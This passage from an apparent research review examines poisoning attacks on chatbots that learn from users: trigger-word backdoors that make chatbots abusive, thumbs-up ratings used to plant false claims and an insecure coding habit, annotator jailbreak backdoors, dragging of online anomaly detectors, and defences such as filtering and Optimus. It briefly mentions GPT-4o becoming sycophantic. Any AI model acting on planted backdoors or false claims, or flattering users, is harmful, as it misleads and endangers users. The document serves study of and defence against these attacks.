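The wording of the abuse also mattered. The simplest agents sent random insults from a collection of 1,351 tweets. Others used GPT-J, a general model with six billion weights, which the researchers prompted to reply rudely to the previous message. At a poisoning rate of 30%, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 1.5% of clean inputs after training on the tweets, 2.0% after GPT-J's abuse and 22.0% after the Reddit-trained chatbot's. Weeks and colleagues think that abuse is easier to learn when it fits the conversation. The context helps the model predict an insult about a hobby that someone has just mentioned, but it doesn't help with a random tweet, so the tweet teaches the model little about when to be abusive.

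Fit can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-J's insults also responded to the conversation but did little better than the tweets on DD-BART's clean inputs. The researchers built the Reddit-trained chatbot from the same base model as DD-BART, which may have made its sentences especially easy for DD-BART to imitate. The ranking also changed when the inputs were toxic. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the tweets did more damage to DD-BART than the Reddit-trained chatbot did (13.8% against 9.6%), and GPT-J's insults worked best on BlenderBot at every rate tested.

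### Making it abusive on cue

In the backdoor attack, the agents tried to make the chatbot toxic only when a trigger word was present. An agent would send a harmless message containing the trigger, wait for the chatbot to answer, and then send abuse. This put the trigger in the context for an abusive response, and repetition across many conversations linked the word to abuse.

The researchers tried two sources of abuse: the same Reddit-trained chatbot as before, and a version they had trained on less data, which repeated itself more. The table shows the percentage of replies that were toxic when clean inputs contained the trigger.

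| Poisoning rate | DD-BART, varied abuse | DD-BART, repetitive abuse | BlenderBot, varied abuse | BlenderBot, repetitive abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 48.8 | 68.3 | 8.1 | 28.4 |
| 10% | 74.8 | 81.6 | 6.5 | 70.6 |
| 20% | 86.0 | 97.2 | 2.5 | 97.2 |
| 30% | 89.6 | 97.0 | 2.2 | 99.5 |
| 40% | 88.8 | 98.1 | 2.4 | 99.9 |

In all of these tests, DD-BART gave toxic replies to fewer than 5% of inputs without the trigger, and BlenderBot to fewer than 1%. Automatic measures of coherence and grammar showed no consistent decline.

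Planting a backdoor is easier in a text classifier, which only sorts texts into categories, than in a chatbot. Weeks and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning 10% of a classifier's training data made the backdoor work more than 99% of the time. The attacker can attach the wrong label directly to a text containing the trigger, and the classifier has only a few labels to choose from. A chatbot has to learn to write whole abusive sentences. And because the attacker controls only one side of the conversation, the chatbot's harmless reply always comes between the trigger and the abuse, which probably weakens the link. The results with repetitive abuse fit this explanation, since the backdoor became almost completely reliable, even in BlenderBot, when there were fewer different sentences to learn. However, software that searches the training data for near-duplicates could find the repeated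 messages.

BlenderBot held out better than DD-BART in most of the tests, though it was still vulnerable to the repetitive backdoor. Its developers had trained it on conversations chosen to display empathy, personality, knowledge and an engaging manner, and Weeks and colleagues suspect that this made the difference. This is plausible because a model that is already likely to reply kindly in many situations needs more poisoned examples to change its replies. But they didn't test the idea by changing only the empathy data, and the two models differed in other ways. BlenderBot was nearly three times as large as DD-BART and had a different base model. It also trained in batches of 128 examples instead of 8, so each update made far fewer, though larger, adjustments to its weights.

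### How much toxicity filters help

Weeks and colleagues tested the obvious defence, removing abuse before training, on DD-BART at a poisoning rate of 30%. Without filtering, 60.5% of toxic inputs drew toxic replies. Filtering the training data with their own classifier cut this to 5.9%, and filtering the chatbot's replies as well cut it to 5.4%. The backdoors almost disappeared, because a filter doesn't have to find every abusive message to break the link with the trigger. Perspective, a widely used moderation service from Google, left the rate at 10.9% even when set to be stricter than recommended. At the recommended setting, it caught 17.3% of the abuse.

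The researchers trained their classifier on examples of abuse similar to the attacker's, which a real operator might not have. When they trained a classifier on insults alone, the share of abuse it caught fell from 97% to 70% in the DD-BART data and from 96% to 60% in the BlenderBot data. The filters were also less effective when attackers adapted their wording to them, and the rate with the strongest defence rose from 5.4% to 18.2%.

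In one respect, the experiment may have made the attack look easier than it would be. For simplicity, Weeks and colleagues left out the satisfaction filter that Hancock and colleagues had recommended. Insults look much like dissatisfaction with the chatbot, so the filter might have removed some of the abuse even though its designers weren't thinking about attackers.

A better toxicity classifier would not stop every kind of poisoning. If an agent politely tells the chatbot that a company is bankrupt when it isn't, the message would pass the toxicity filter because it contains no abuse, and the chatbot would learn it as a suitable thing to say. Weeks and colleagues did not test false claims, so their rates don't measure how well this would work.

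### Repairing the data instead of deleting it

*Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same team, describes a defence for operators whose classifiers miss some toxic responses. The system first looks for toxic responses by prompting LLaMA-2-Chat, a model that Meta trained to refuse harmful requests, with each conversation and a question about whether it would be safe to continue. If the answer is no, the system marks the response as toxic. This method found 86% of the responses in a test set of offensive conversations, compared with 52% for Perspective and 55% for OpenAI's moderation service.

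Optimus then replaces each flagged response with a harmless one, which the researchers call healing data. The replacement can be a fixed apology, or LLaMA-2-Chat can write a kind reply that suits the context. The operator fine-tunes the chatbot on the repaired data and finishes with a round of preference tuning, in which the replacement counts as the better answer and the toxic original as the worse one. This last step increases the average of

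$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{heal}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{heal}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{toxic}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{toxic}} \mid x)}\right)$$

where $x$ is the context, $\pi$ is the chatbot in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this step. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the chatbot stays to the copy. The expression grows when the kind reply becomes more likely than it was in the copy, or the toxic reply less likely. The hope is that the chatbot will also become less likely to give toxic replies that the classifier missed.

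The main test targeted a seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2-Chat. In one experiment, 30% of the training data was offensive. In another, 10% was toxic in less obvious ways, such as agreeing with a hateful remark, giving a stereotyped opinion or ignoring signs that a user might self-harm. The table shows the percentage of toxic replies to toxic inputs, with replacements written to suit the context.

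| Treatment | Offensive data | Subtler data |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 8.8 | 13.1 |
| Poisoning, no defence | 50.8 | 59.6 |
| Deleting flagged examples | 28.2 | 44.1 |
| Replacing them | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| Replacing them, then preference tuning | 1.2 | 3.2 |

Deletion left more than half of the toxic replies in place, because the examples the classifier missed were enough to teach the behaviour. Replacement reduced toxic replies much more with the same classifier. For 22,000 examples, all of Optimus's steps together took about 4.1 hours on two processors, compared with 1.2 hours for ordinary fine-tuning.

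Cheruvu and colleagues' claim that Optimus tolerates extremely biased classifiers is only partly true. In each test, they weakened the classifier so that it caught only 15% of one kind of subtle toxicity. For stereotyped opinions and ignored risks, the rate of toxic replies stayed close to the 13.1% of an unpoisoned chatbot. For agreement with hateful remarks, the most common kind in the data, the rate was 46%, which is better than with no defence but still unsafe.

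Cheruvu and colleagues also repeated the 2023 attack on DD-BART, using the agents that adapted to filters. Without a defence, 54.8% of toxic inputs drew toxic replies. The strongest filter from the earlier study cut this to 18.1%, and Optimus cut it to 0.6%. For inputs containing a backdoor trigger, the corresponding rates were 62.2%, 15.6% and 0.04%. These results are very good, but they come from the team that designed the defence and cover only abuse. Optimus can only repair what its classifier flags as unsafe, so it offers no obvious protection against the polite lie about a company.

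### Do the results apply to current chatbots?

DD-BART and BlenderBot are tiny and old by current standards. Weeks and colleagues could not attack ChatGPT or GPT-3 this way because they had no means of fine-tuning them, and they lacked the computing power for larger open models. The later test on LLaMA-2-Chat shows that a model with safety training can still learn toxic behaviour from poisoned data. But the toxic examples came from ready-made datasets, so the test doesn't show that users could get such examples into the training data by chatting. The chatbot also gave almost no toxic replies to clean inputs, and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023.

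The closest recent evidence on false claims comes from *Layer of Truth* (2025), which continued the general training of language models on text containing false facts. The models repeated the falsehoods and invented plausible reasons for them. With longer exposure, their writing became repetitive and incoherent, but they kept giving the false answers. This suggests that further training can implant a lasting falsehood. But the text did not come from conversations with users, so the study doesn't show whether an attacker could supply enough of it that way.

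More basically, current assistants may not learn by imitating their users at all. Hancock and colleagues' chatbot made small talk, where both sides play the same role. An assistant mostly answers questions, and if it imitated its users it would learn to ask questions instead. Hancock and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether users' messages would still be useful when the chatbot and the user have different roles.

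Newer methods use people's messages less directly. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that treats the user's next message as a comment on the model's answer. It trains the model towards the answer it would have given if it had seen that message first. The model no longer imitates the user's words, but they still affect what it learns. An attacker would have to write a follow-up that made the model change a true answer into a false one. The experiments on DD-BART did not test this kind of attack.

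Research on such methods is at an early stage, even when no attackers are involved. According to the 2026 paper, effective ways of learning directly from users' conversations are still lacking. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that models improved when they learned from real conversations, but its experiments used a fixed set of them. It leaves to future work deployed chatbots that keep updating themselves from their users, which is the case that matters most for persistence.

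## Can thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings implant false claims?

Some operators train their assistants on users' ratings, even if they don't want them to imitate users. Ratings probably helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025. That was a change of tone, and researchers have often described preference tuning as shallow, meaning that it changes a model's tone, style and caution but not its factual knowledge. *LLM Hypnosis*, which Hillel and colleagues released in July 2025 and later revised, tested whether ratings could also plant false claims.

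In tests, ratings could implant false claims under some conditions. When a question listed a true statement and a false one, a small model trained on poisoned ratings chose the false one much more often than before. When the model had to answer in its own words, it mostly did not state the false facts, although it often showed an insecure coding habit.

### Rewarding one side of an even choice

Before attackers can reward a lie, they have to get the model to produce it, and asking about wags is unlikely to work. In one example from Hillel and colleagues, the model normally answered that Wag is a dog-walking app. Ordering the model to repeat the lie doesn't help much either. It may obey every time, but training on an answer it was certain to give hardly changes the model.

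The attacker therefore looks for prompts that make a true and a false answer about equally likely, then gives the false answer a thumbs up whenever it appears and the true answer a thumbs down. The prompt should also resemble the question that other users will ask later. The attacker can include that question in the prompt, hoping that training will link the false answer to the question and not just to the odd request around it.

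Hillel and colleagues checked whether models would supply both answers, using GPT-5 as well as their two small models. GPT-5's answers were close to the even split they wanted. They did not train GPT-5, so this check does not show how easily a large model would learn the lie. It does suggest that skill at following instructions is no protection at this stage, since a model that reliably follows the attacker's prompt will keep producing false answers for the attacker to reward.

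### From a thumbs up to a change in the weights

Most of the experiments used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a form of preference tuning that Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024). KTO needs only a verdict of good or bad on a single answer, which a thumbs up or thumbs down provides.

For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, KTO first measures how much training has changed the answer's probability:

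$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training. This quantity, called the implied reward, is zero at the start. If training doubles the probability of the answer, it rises to about 0.69. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\right]$$

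where

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{after a thumbs up} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{after a thumbs down} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the feedback dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $\sigma$ again maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the model has drifted overall from the frozen copy. The loss falls as a liked answer's implied reward rises above $z_0$ or a disliked answer's falls below it. The number $\beta$ sets how soon further changes in the implied reward stop affecting the loss. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much a thumbs up and a thumbs down count, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever applies to the answer.

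Hillel and colleagues set both the weight on good ratings, $\lambda_D$, and the weight on bad ratings, $\lambda_U$, to 1, but an operator might not. If there is only one good rating for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15 and $\lambda_U$ to 1, so that the bad examples don't outweigh the good ones. An attacker's thumbs up would then count at least ten times as much as an honest user's thumbs down.

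Hillel and colleagues also tested DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \sigma(\beta m)\right], \qquad m = r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $m$ is the gap between their implied rewards. Optimus finishes with this same objective, and $\beta$ has the same role here as there. A lone thumbs up does not make a pair, so a user can poison DPO only if the chatbot shows two answers and asks which is better, or if the operator assembles pairs from separate ratings.

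### Why a certain answer teaches little

The gradient shows how strongly each example pushes on the weights. For an answer with a thumbs up, the gradient of the KTO loss is

$$-\lambda_D\, \beta\, \sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad u = \beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that the model can give only two answers to a prompt, the false one with probability $p$ and the true one with probability $1-p$. Let $s$ be the lead of the false answer in the scores from which the model computes these probabilities, so that $p = \sigma(s)$. Then

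$$\frac{d \log p}{d s} = 1 - p$$

A thumbs-up pushes up the false answer's score with a strength of only 0.01 if the model already gives that answer 99% of the time, and 0.5 if it gives it half the time. The push would be stronger still for a very unlikely answer, but the attacker would rarely see that answer. If the model gives the false answer with probability $p$, the average push per attempt is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. Giving the true answers a thumbs-down adds the same amount again.

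The advantage of an even choice comes from the factor $1-p$. Hillel and colleagues explain the attack's strength slightly differently, saying that it selects prompts whose initial implied reward is near zero. But the model and its frozen copy are identical at the start of training, so the implied reward is exactly zero for every answer to every prompt.

The other factor in the gradient, $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, is largest when $u$ is zero and approaches zero when $u$ is very large in either direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues regard this as a possible protection against bad ratings. A liked answer to which the model now assigns a very low probability may be mislabelled, and KTO largely ignores it. The attack gets around this protection because, on a prompt where the false answer starts at 50% probability, that answer's implied reward can never exceed 0.69, and with the usual $\beta$ of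 0.1 the factor stays close to its maximum.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that when people disagree about two answers to the same prompt, an update with equal $\lambda$ weights favours the majority's preferred answer. This is reassuring for popular questions, but an attacker can become the majority by choosing a subject that no honest user has rated.

### The experiment

Hillel and colleagues ran their main experiments on Zephyr-7B and checked the results on a second small model, Qwen 2.5-7B. The main test used 2,000 rated examples. Of these, 200 were poisoned, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that stood in for honest users. They updated the model about 60 times, each time on 33 examples, of which three or four on average were poisoned. Training took less than an hour on one processor.

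They tried to plant three kinds of material. The first was the claim that two invented animals, the wag and the drizzle, exist. The second was a set of four false financial headlines, including an emergency interest rate rise of 1.5 percentage points by the Federal Reserve and a 9% fall in the S&P 500 in one day. The third was a habit of writing code that switches off the check that a program is connected to the genuine server. Such code still runs, but an eavesdropper could pose as the server.

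A script assembled the attacker's records from prompts, answers and ratings, so no hostile user rated answers by hand. This is a reasonable shortcut because a separate check showed that models do produce both answers, but it means that every poisoned record was tidy and entered the training data.

The researchers tested the trained models in two ways. In the multiple-choice test, the model picked between the false statement and an ordinary answer. In the open-ended test, it answered freely, and GPT-4o scored each answer for repeating the planted claim (70% of the total) and for subtler signs of influence (30%). An answer counted as poisoned if its total was at least 0.4, so subtler signs alone were not enough. The researchers checked a large sample of GPT-4o's judgements by hand and, after improving its instructions, agreed with every judgement in the final check.

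The researchers also tested how much preference tuning could teach under ideal conditions by putting the false answers directly into the training data as liked replies to plain questions, which an ordinary user cannot do.

| Planted material | Attacker's access | Test | Result before the attack | Result after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | Training data | Multiple choice | – | 97% |
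| False claims | Training data | Open-ended | – | 93% |
| Invented animal | Prompts and ratings | Multiple choice | 5% | 51% and 65% |
| False financial news | Prompts and ratings | Multiple choice | 34% | 80.7% |
| Insecure code | Prompts and ratings | Open-ended | – | 60% |

The results with direct access are strong evidence that preference tuning can change more than style. When a tenth of the examples were poisoned, the model adopted the falsehoods almost completely, both when choosing answers and when writing them. Its score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

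### How much the multiple-choice results prove

In the user-level attack on the invented animal, Zephyr clearly preferred the false claim only in the run where it chose that claim 65% of the time. Before the attack, it almost always rejected the claim. A model guessing at random between the two options would choose the false one half the time, so at 51% Zephyr had only stopped preferring the ordinary answer.

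The false news reached a higher percentage than the animal, but it also started higher, perhaps because a headline about a real institution seems plausible to a model that can't check the date. Measured by odds, the ratings had a larger effect on the animal. The odds of choosing the false statement rose at least nineteenfold for the animal and about eightfold for the news.

A 10% poisoning rate is also far above what one user could normally reach. An operator with a million honest ratings would have to receive about 111,000 hostile ones. Hillel and colleagues therefore tested dilution by mixing 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones, and the attack still succeeded 73% of the time. At 33 examples per adjustment, most adjustments would have included no poisoned examples, so the result challenges the assumption that a few malicious ratings will have no effect when honest ratings far outnumber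 them. Even so, the poisoning rate was about 1%, roughly a hundred times higher than with 100 hostile ratings among a million.

The training settings may also have helped the attacker. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each adjustment. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that a rate of 0.000005 worked best for KTO across all their set-ups, including those that adjust only a small set of added weights, as the method used on Zephyr does. The multiple-choice experiments used a rate of 0.0001, which is twenty times higher. For the open-ended experiments, Hillel and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.00002 and went through the data three times, which they said prevented "model collapse".

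This raises a doubt about the multiple-choice results. If the higher learning rate tended to make the model's free writing break down, some of the models that chose the false statement may have been poor chatbots. The test of general ability might not have revealed this, because it is also multiple choice. An operator who read a few of the new model's answers might never have released it. Repeating the attack at the recommended rate would show how much of the effect remains.

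### When the model answers in its own words

Most people ask a chatbot open-ended questions, such as what a wag is or what the Federal Reserve has done lately, rather than giving it two statements to choose between. When Hillel and colleagues tested such questions, neither the invented facts nor the false news from the user-level attack carried over to the answers at ordinary volumes. Even in a run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, only 16% of the answers were poisoned. Varying the wording of the hostile prompts raised the attack's success rate on open-ended questions by only about 2.5 percentage points.

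This weakens the paper's broadest claim, that a small number of interactions can make a model assert false claims about wags in contexts very different from the attack. A user who had no part in the attack and simply asked about the animal would probably have received an ordinary answer.

In the direct-access test, Zephyr learned to state the falsehoods freely, doing so 93% of the time after training on plain questions. The difficulty seems to be carrying the falsehoods over from the attacker's unusual prompts to another user's plain one. In the user-level attack, the records taught the model to prefer a false statement when a prompt set it beside a true one. A multiple-choice question has much the same form, but an open question does not, so the model may have learned the preference mainly for prompts that contain both statements. The attacker's odd wording would then work somewhat like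 an accidental backdoor trigger, tying the lie to a kind of prompt that ordinary users never type. This explanation fits the results, but Hillel and colleagues did not test it separately.

Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers. Here the hostile prompts began with a normal programming request, and the unwanted behaviour was one small setting in an otherwise normal program. Zephyr could already write that setting, so it did not need to recall a new fact. Programmers also ask for code in much the same way as the attacker did, so the model did not have to generalise as far. If this explanation is right, attackers may find it easier to encourage a behaviour that a model can already produce than to teach it something new, but one coding fault is not enough evidence to establish that.

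The effects were also much smaller with DPO, at 11% and 5%. Hillel and colleagues used the same model, data and poisoning rates for both methods, and kept the other settings as close as they could. They conclude that the weakness is not specific to one training method. Their results support that, but DPO was considerably harder to poison than KTO in this comparison, which matters to an operator choosing between them.

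### Earlier attacks by people with more access

Before anyone tested ordinary users in this way, researchers had studied attacks by annotators, the people a company recruits to compare answers. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), a dishonest annotator tries to plant a backdoor, a secret word that makes a model obey any harmful request. The annotator writes harmful prompts that end with the word and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. Like an ordinary user, the annotator cannot write the answers, but they come from a model that has not yet had safety training, and the annotator's choices go directly into the training data.

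The company in this scenario uses the older, two-stage form of preference tuning. It first trains a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people will prefer. It then trains the chat model to generate new answers that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights by changing part of a public set of about 42,500 comparisons.

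The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, the smaller one scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs, whether or not they contained the secret word. When the researchers poisoned 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, that figure fell to 42.5% for pairs containing the word. Producing a working backdoor in the finished chat model took more poisoned data, about 5% or more than 2,000 comparisons, and the larger model was no safer than the smaller one.

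The second stage is harder to attack because the annotator doesn't directly control it. The chat model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the chat model can learn the behaviour only if it produces harmful answers to prompts with the secret word and is rewarded for them. Poisoning 3% of the data was enough if the chat model went through the data twice, or if the attacker wanted harmful answers on only one topic. Rando and Tramèr thought that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker, but warned that checking the data could become harder if companies automatically learned from the feedback of millions of untrusted users.

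In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2025, first released in 2024), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues asked whether DPO is easier to poison because it has no separate reward model. Using the same public comparisons, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some of them and added a trigger to the prompts. When they picked the examples at random, they needed to poison 4% to 5% of the data, about as much as before.

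When the researchers chose which examples to poison, poisoning 0.5% of the data made a Llama 2 model's answers about as harmful as poisoning 4% at random. To choose the examples, they trained a model on clean data, measured how strongly it favoured the better answer in each pair, and swapped the labels where that preference was strongest. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the poisoned models' answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.42 with the chosen examples and 3.43 with the random ones, in both cases after five passes through the data.

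An ordinary user could not use this method, because it requires the whole dataset and a model trained on it. The most useful examples to poison also differed between models, so an attacker could not reliably find them with a different, public model. Without a trigger, the attack needed far more poisoned data. Poisoning a carefully chosen 25% of the data had about the same effect as poisoning a random 50%.

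| | Rando and Tramèr | Pathmanathan and colleagues | Hillel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Dishonest annotator | Someone who can change labels in the dataset | Ordinary user |
| Aim | Harmful answers to any prompt with a trigger | Harmful answers, with or without a trigger | One false claim or coding habit |
| Training method | Reward model, then chat model | DPO | KTO, with checks on DPO |
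| Poisoning rate | About 5%, or 3% for one topic | 4% to 5% at random, 0.5% if carefully chosen (both with a trigger) | 10% in the main test, about 1% in the dilution test |

The percentages in the last row can't be used to rank the attackers, because their aims are so different. Pathmanathan and colleagues needed a lot of poisoned data to make a model more harmful in general without a trigger. A user who plants a claim about wags has no secret trigger either, but needs to change the model on only one subject. That probably explains why 100 examples among 10,000 could have a measurable effect. Rando and Tramèr likewise found that attacks with a narrow target needed less poisoned data.

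### Distance from a commercial chatbot

The annotator studies also suggest that the operator's training method matters. In the KTO and DPO experiments, ratings changed the chatbot's weights directly. Many operators add an intermediate step. Meta trained a separate model to predict people's judgements before using its users' ratings to improve BlenderBot, and OpenAI combines users' approval with other reward signals. To implant a false claim, an attacker would first have to corrupt such a signal, and training on that signal would then have to transfer the claim to the chatbot. Rando and Tramèr found that this second step took about ten times as much poisoned data as the first, and nobody has shown that users can achieve it with thumbs-up ratings.

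Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few claims on a small scale and that companies may already have filters that stop the attack. They did not attack a commercial training pipeline, and their simulation did not check for repeated prompts, accounts that always rate the same subject, or liked answers that are false. Their attacker's prompts were also quite unlike normal questions, so a person reading the records would probably have noticed them. More natural prompts might be harder to notice and might also make the model more likely to repeat the lie when asked ordinary questions, but the attacker would have to find natural questions to which the model already gives the false answer about half of the time.

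## Do honest users dilute a gradual attack?

In the simplest learning systems, a large amount of honest input outweighs a little hostile input, because all the honest input affects the quantity the attacker is trying to change. Language models are harder to predict. In several experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, and in one set of experiments, adding clean data made the attack stronger.

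### A detector that an attacker can drag

The basic theory comes from network security. An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when traffic differs too much from it. Normal traffic changes over time, so many detectors keep learning from what they accept. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses one of the simplest. This detector represents each request as a point and keeps a running average of the accepted points, called the centre. It accepts a new point only if it is within a distance $r$ of the centre, and then updates the centre to include it.

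Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept a harmful request that lies well outside this circle. Sending it now would raise an alarm, so the attacker first sends a harmless point just inside the circle, on the side nearest the harmful request. The detector accepts the point, and the centre moves slightly in that direction. The circle moves with it, so the next point can lie a little further out. Each point is inside the circle when it arrives, although the later ones would have been outside the original circle. Eventually the circle covers the harmful request.

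How fast this works depends on the detector's memory. Suppose it remembers $n$ points and drops an old one whenever a new one arrives. If it picks the old point at random, that point lies at the current centre $c$ on average, so a new point $x$ moves the centre, on average, to

$$c' = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - c)$$

The attacker does best by placing $x$ at distance $r$ from $c$, in the direction of the target. Each attack point then moves the centre by $r/n$. Measured in radii, the displacement after $i$ attack points is

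$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}$$

With $n = 1{,}000$, moving the centre by five radii takes 5,000 points.

A detector with unlimited memory never drops anything, so each new point counts for less than the one before. The first attack point is one of $n+1$, the second is one of $n+2$, and so on. The displacement is therefore

$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

The sum can't exceed the logarithm because it is smaller than the area under the curve $1/x$ between $n$ and $n+i$. A displacement of $D$ radii therefore takes at least $n(e^D - 1)$ points, which is about 147,000 for five radii and $n = 1{,}000$.

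A detector with unlimited memory adapts very slowly when honest traffic changes, though, because it gives a request from three years ago the same weight as one from this morning. Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping whichever old point was closest to the new one, which should preserve more variety in the detector's memory. The attack still progressed at a steady rate, and in data with many dimensions it progressed faster than against the simple detector.

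### An attacker with a small share of the traffic

These calculations assume that the attacker sends everything the detector learns from. Now suppose the attacker sends only a share $v$ of the points, and honest users send the rest. If the honest points still average out at the original centre, they pull the detector back. When the centre has moved by $D$ radii, a hostile point pushes it outwards by $1/n$, and an honest point pulls it back by $D/n$ on average. The expected change per point is

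$$\frac{v}{n} - \frac{(1-v)D}{n}$$

which is zero when

$$D = \frac{v}{1-v}$$

Honest points pull the centre back weakly at first, then more strongly as it moves away from them, until they balance the attack. An attacker who sends 5% of the traffic can move the centre only about 0.05 radii, and continuing the attack for longer doesn't move it further. If $n$ is 1,000, the centre covers half of that distance in about the first 730 points, counting both honest and hostile ones.

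The table shows what an attacker needs to achieve different displacements when $n = 1{,}000$. The two middle columns assume that the attacker sends all the input. The last column gives the share of input, $D/(1+D)$, that an attacker would need against steady honest traffic.

| Displacement in radii | Attack points, fixed memory | Attack points, unlimited memory | Share needed against honest traffic |
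|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 105 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 649 | 33% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,718 | 50% |
| 5 | 5,000 | about 147,000 | 83% |

Real attacks may not need to move the detector far. Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on recorded web requests and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. The attacks lay outside the circle by only 0.06 to 0.18 of its radius, and over that range unlimited memory makes little difference. An attacker would have needed to send about 5% to 15% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack, the formula gave a threshold of 15.2%, and in simulation the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. On a busy website, even 5% would be a lot of requests.

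The stalling result depends on two assumptions about honest users. The first is that the detector keeps accepting their points after the centre has moved. If it starts rejecting them, fewer points pull the centre back and the attack can speed up. Kloft and Laskov therefore suggested monitoring the false alarm rate and, if it gets too high, restoring a safe version and pausing updates. The second assumption is that honest traffic stays the same on average. This simplifies the mathematics, but the reason for updating the detector is that honest traffic can change.

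Detectors that operators retrain at intervals have a similar weakness. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) evaluated ways of poisoning a detector that learns the main patterns of variation in network traffic, and developed a defence. An attacker who plans to flood part of a network can first add irregular traffic there, so that the retrained detector treats large swings as normal. In a "boiling frog" attack, the attacker adds a little during one training period and slightly more in each later one. No period stands out much from the one before, because each retraining widens the range of traffic that the detector accepts. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) later studied the same problem in neural-network detectors that keep learning in industrial control systems.

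### When the number matters more than the share

Honest users may not dilute an attack on a language model the way honest data does in Kloft and Laskov's detector. If they did, a hundred hostile ratings among a million would achieve almost nothing. The strongest evidence against relying on such dilution comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and planted a backdoor that made the models write gibberish after a trigger. For every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

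That experiment covered the general training a model goes through before it becomes a chatbot. The same researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public service, to answer in German whenever a question contained a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made the backdoor work more than 80% of the time, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The same number of poisoned examples is a hundred times more diluted in the largest set than in the smallest. Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, gave a similar result with a backdoor that made it obey harmful requests.

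The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the learning rate. With 1,000 training examples, it rose from 20 to 90 when Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting. An attacker can't see the operator's learning rate, so they can't know in advance how many examples would be enough.

Many earlier experiments can't separate the effect of the number of hostile conversations from the effect of their share of the training data. Weeks and colleagues, for example, always updated their chatbots on the same amount of data, so a higher poisoning rate also meant more hostile conversations. Hillel and colleagues ran a single dilution test, and its result fits the idea that the number matters more, but the test used only multiple-choice questions.

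### Does unrelated clean data push back?

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean data they are trained on. That may explain the results for models trained from scratch, but it can't explain the fine-tuning results, where the model stayed the same and only the amount of clean data changed.

Another possible explanation is that clean data on other subjects hardly pushes back on what the attacker planted. Suppose the planted answer is $y^*$ to the question $x^*$, and the operator now trains on an honest example with question $x$ and answer $y$. With plain gradient training and a small learning rate $\eta$, this changes the log-probability of the planted answer by roughly

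$$\eta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x^*) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

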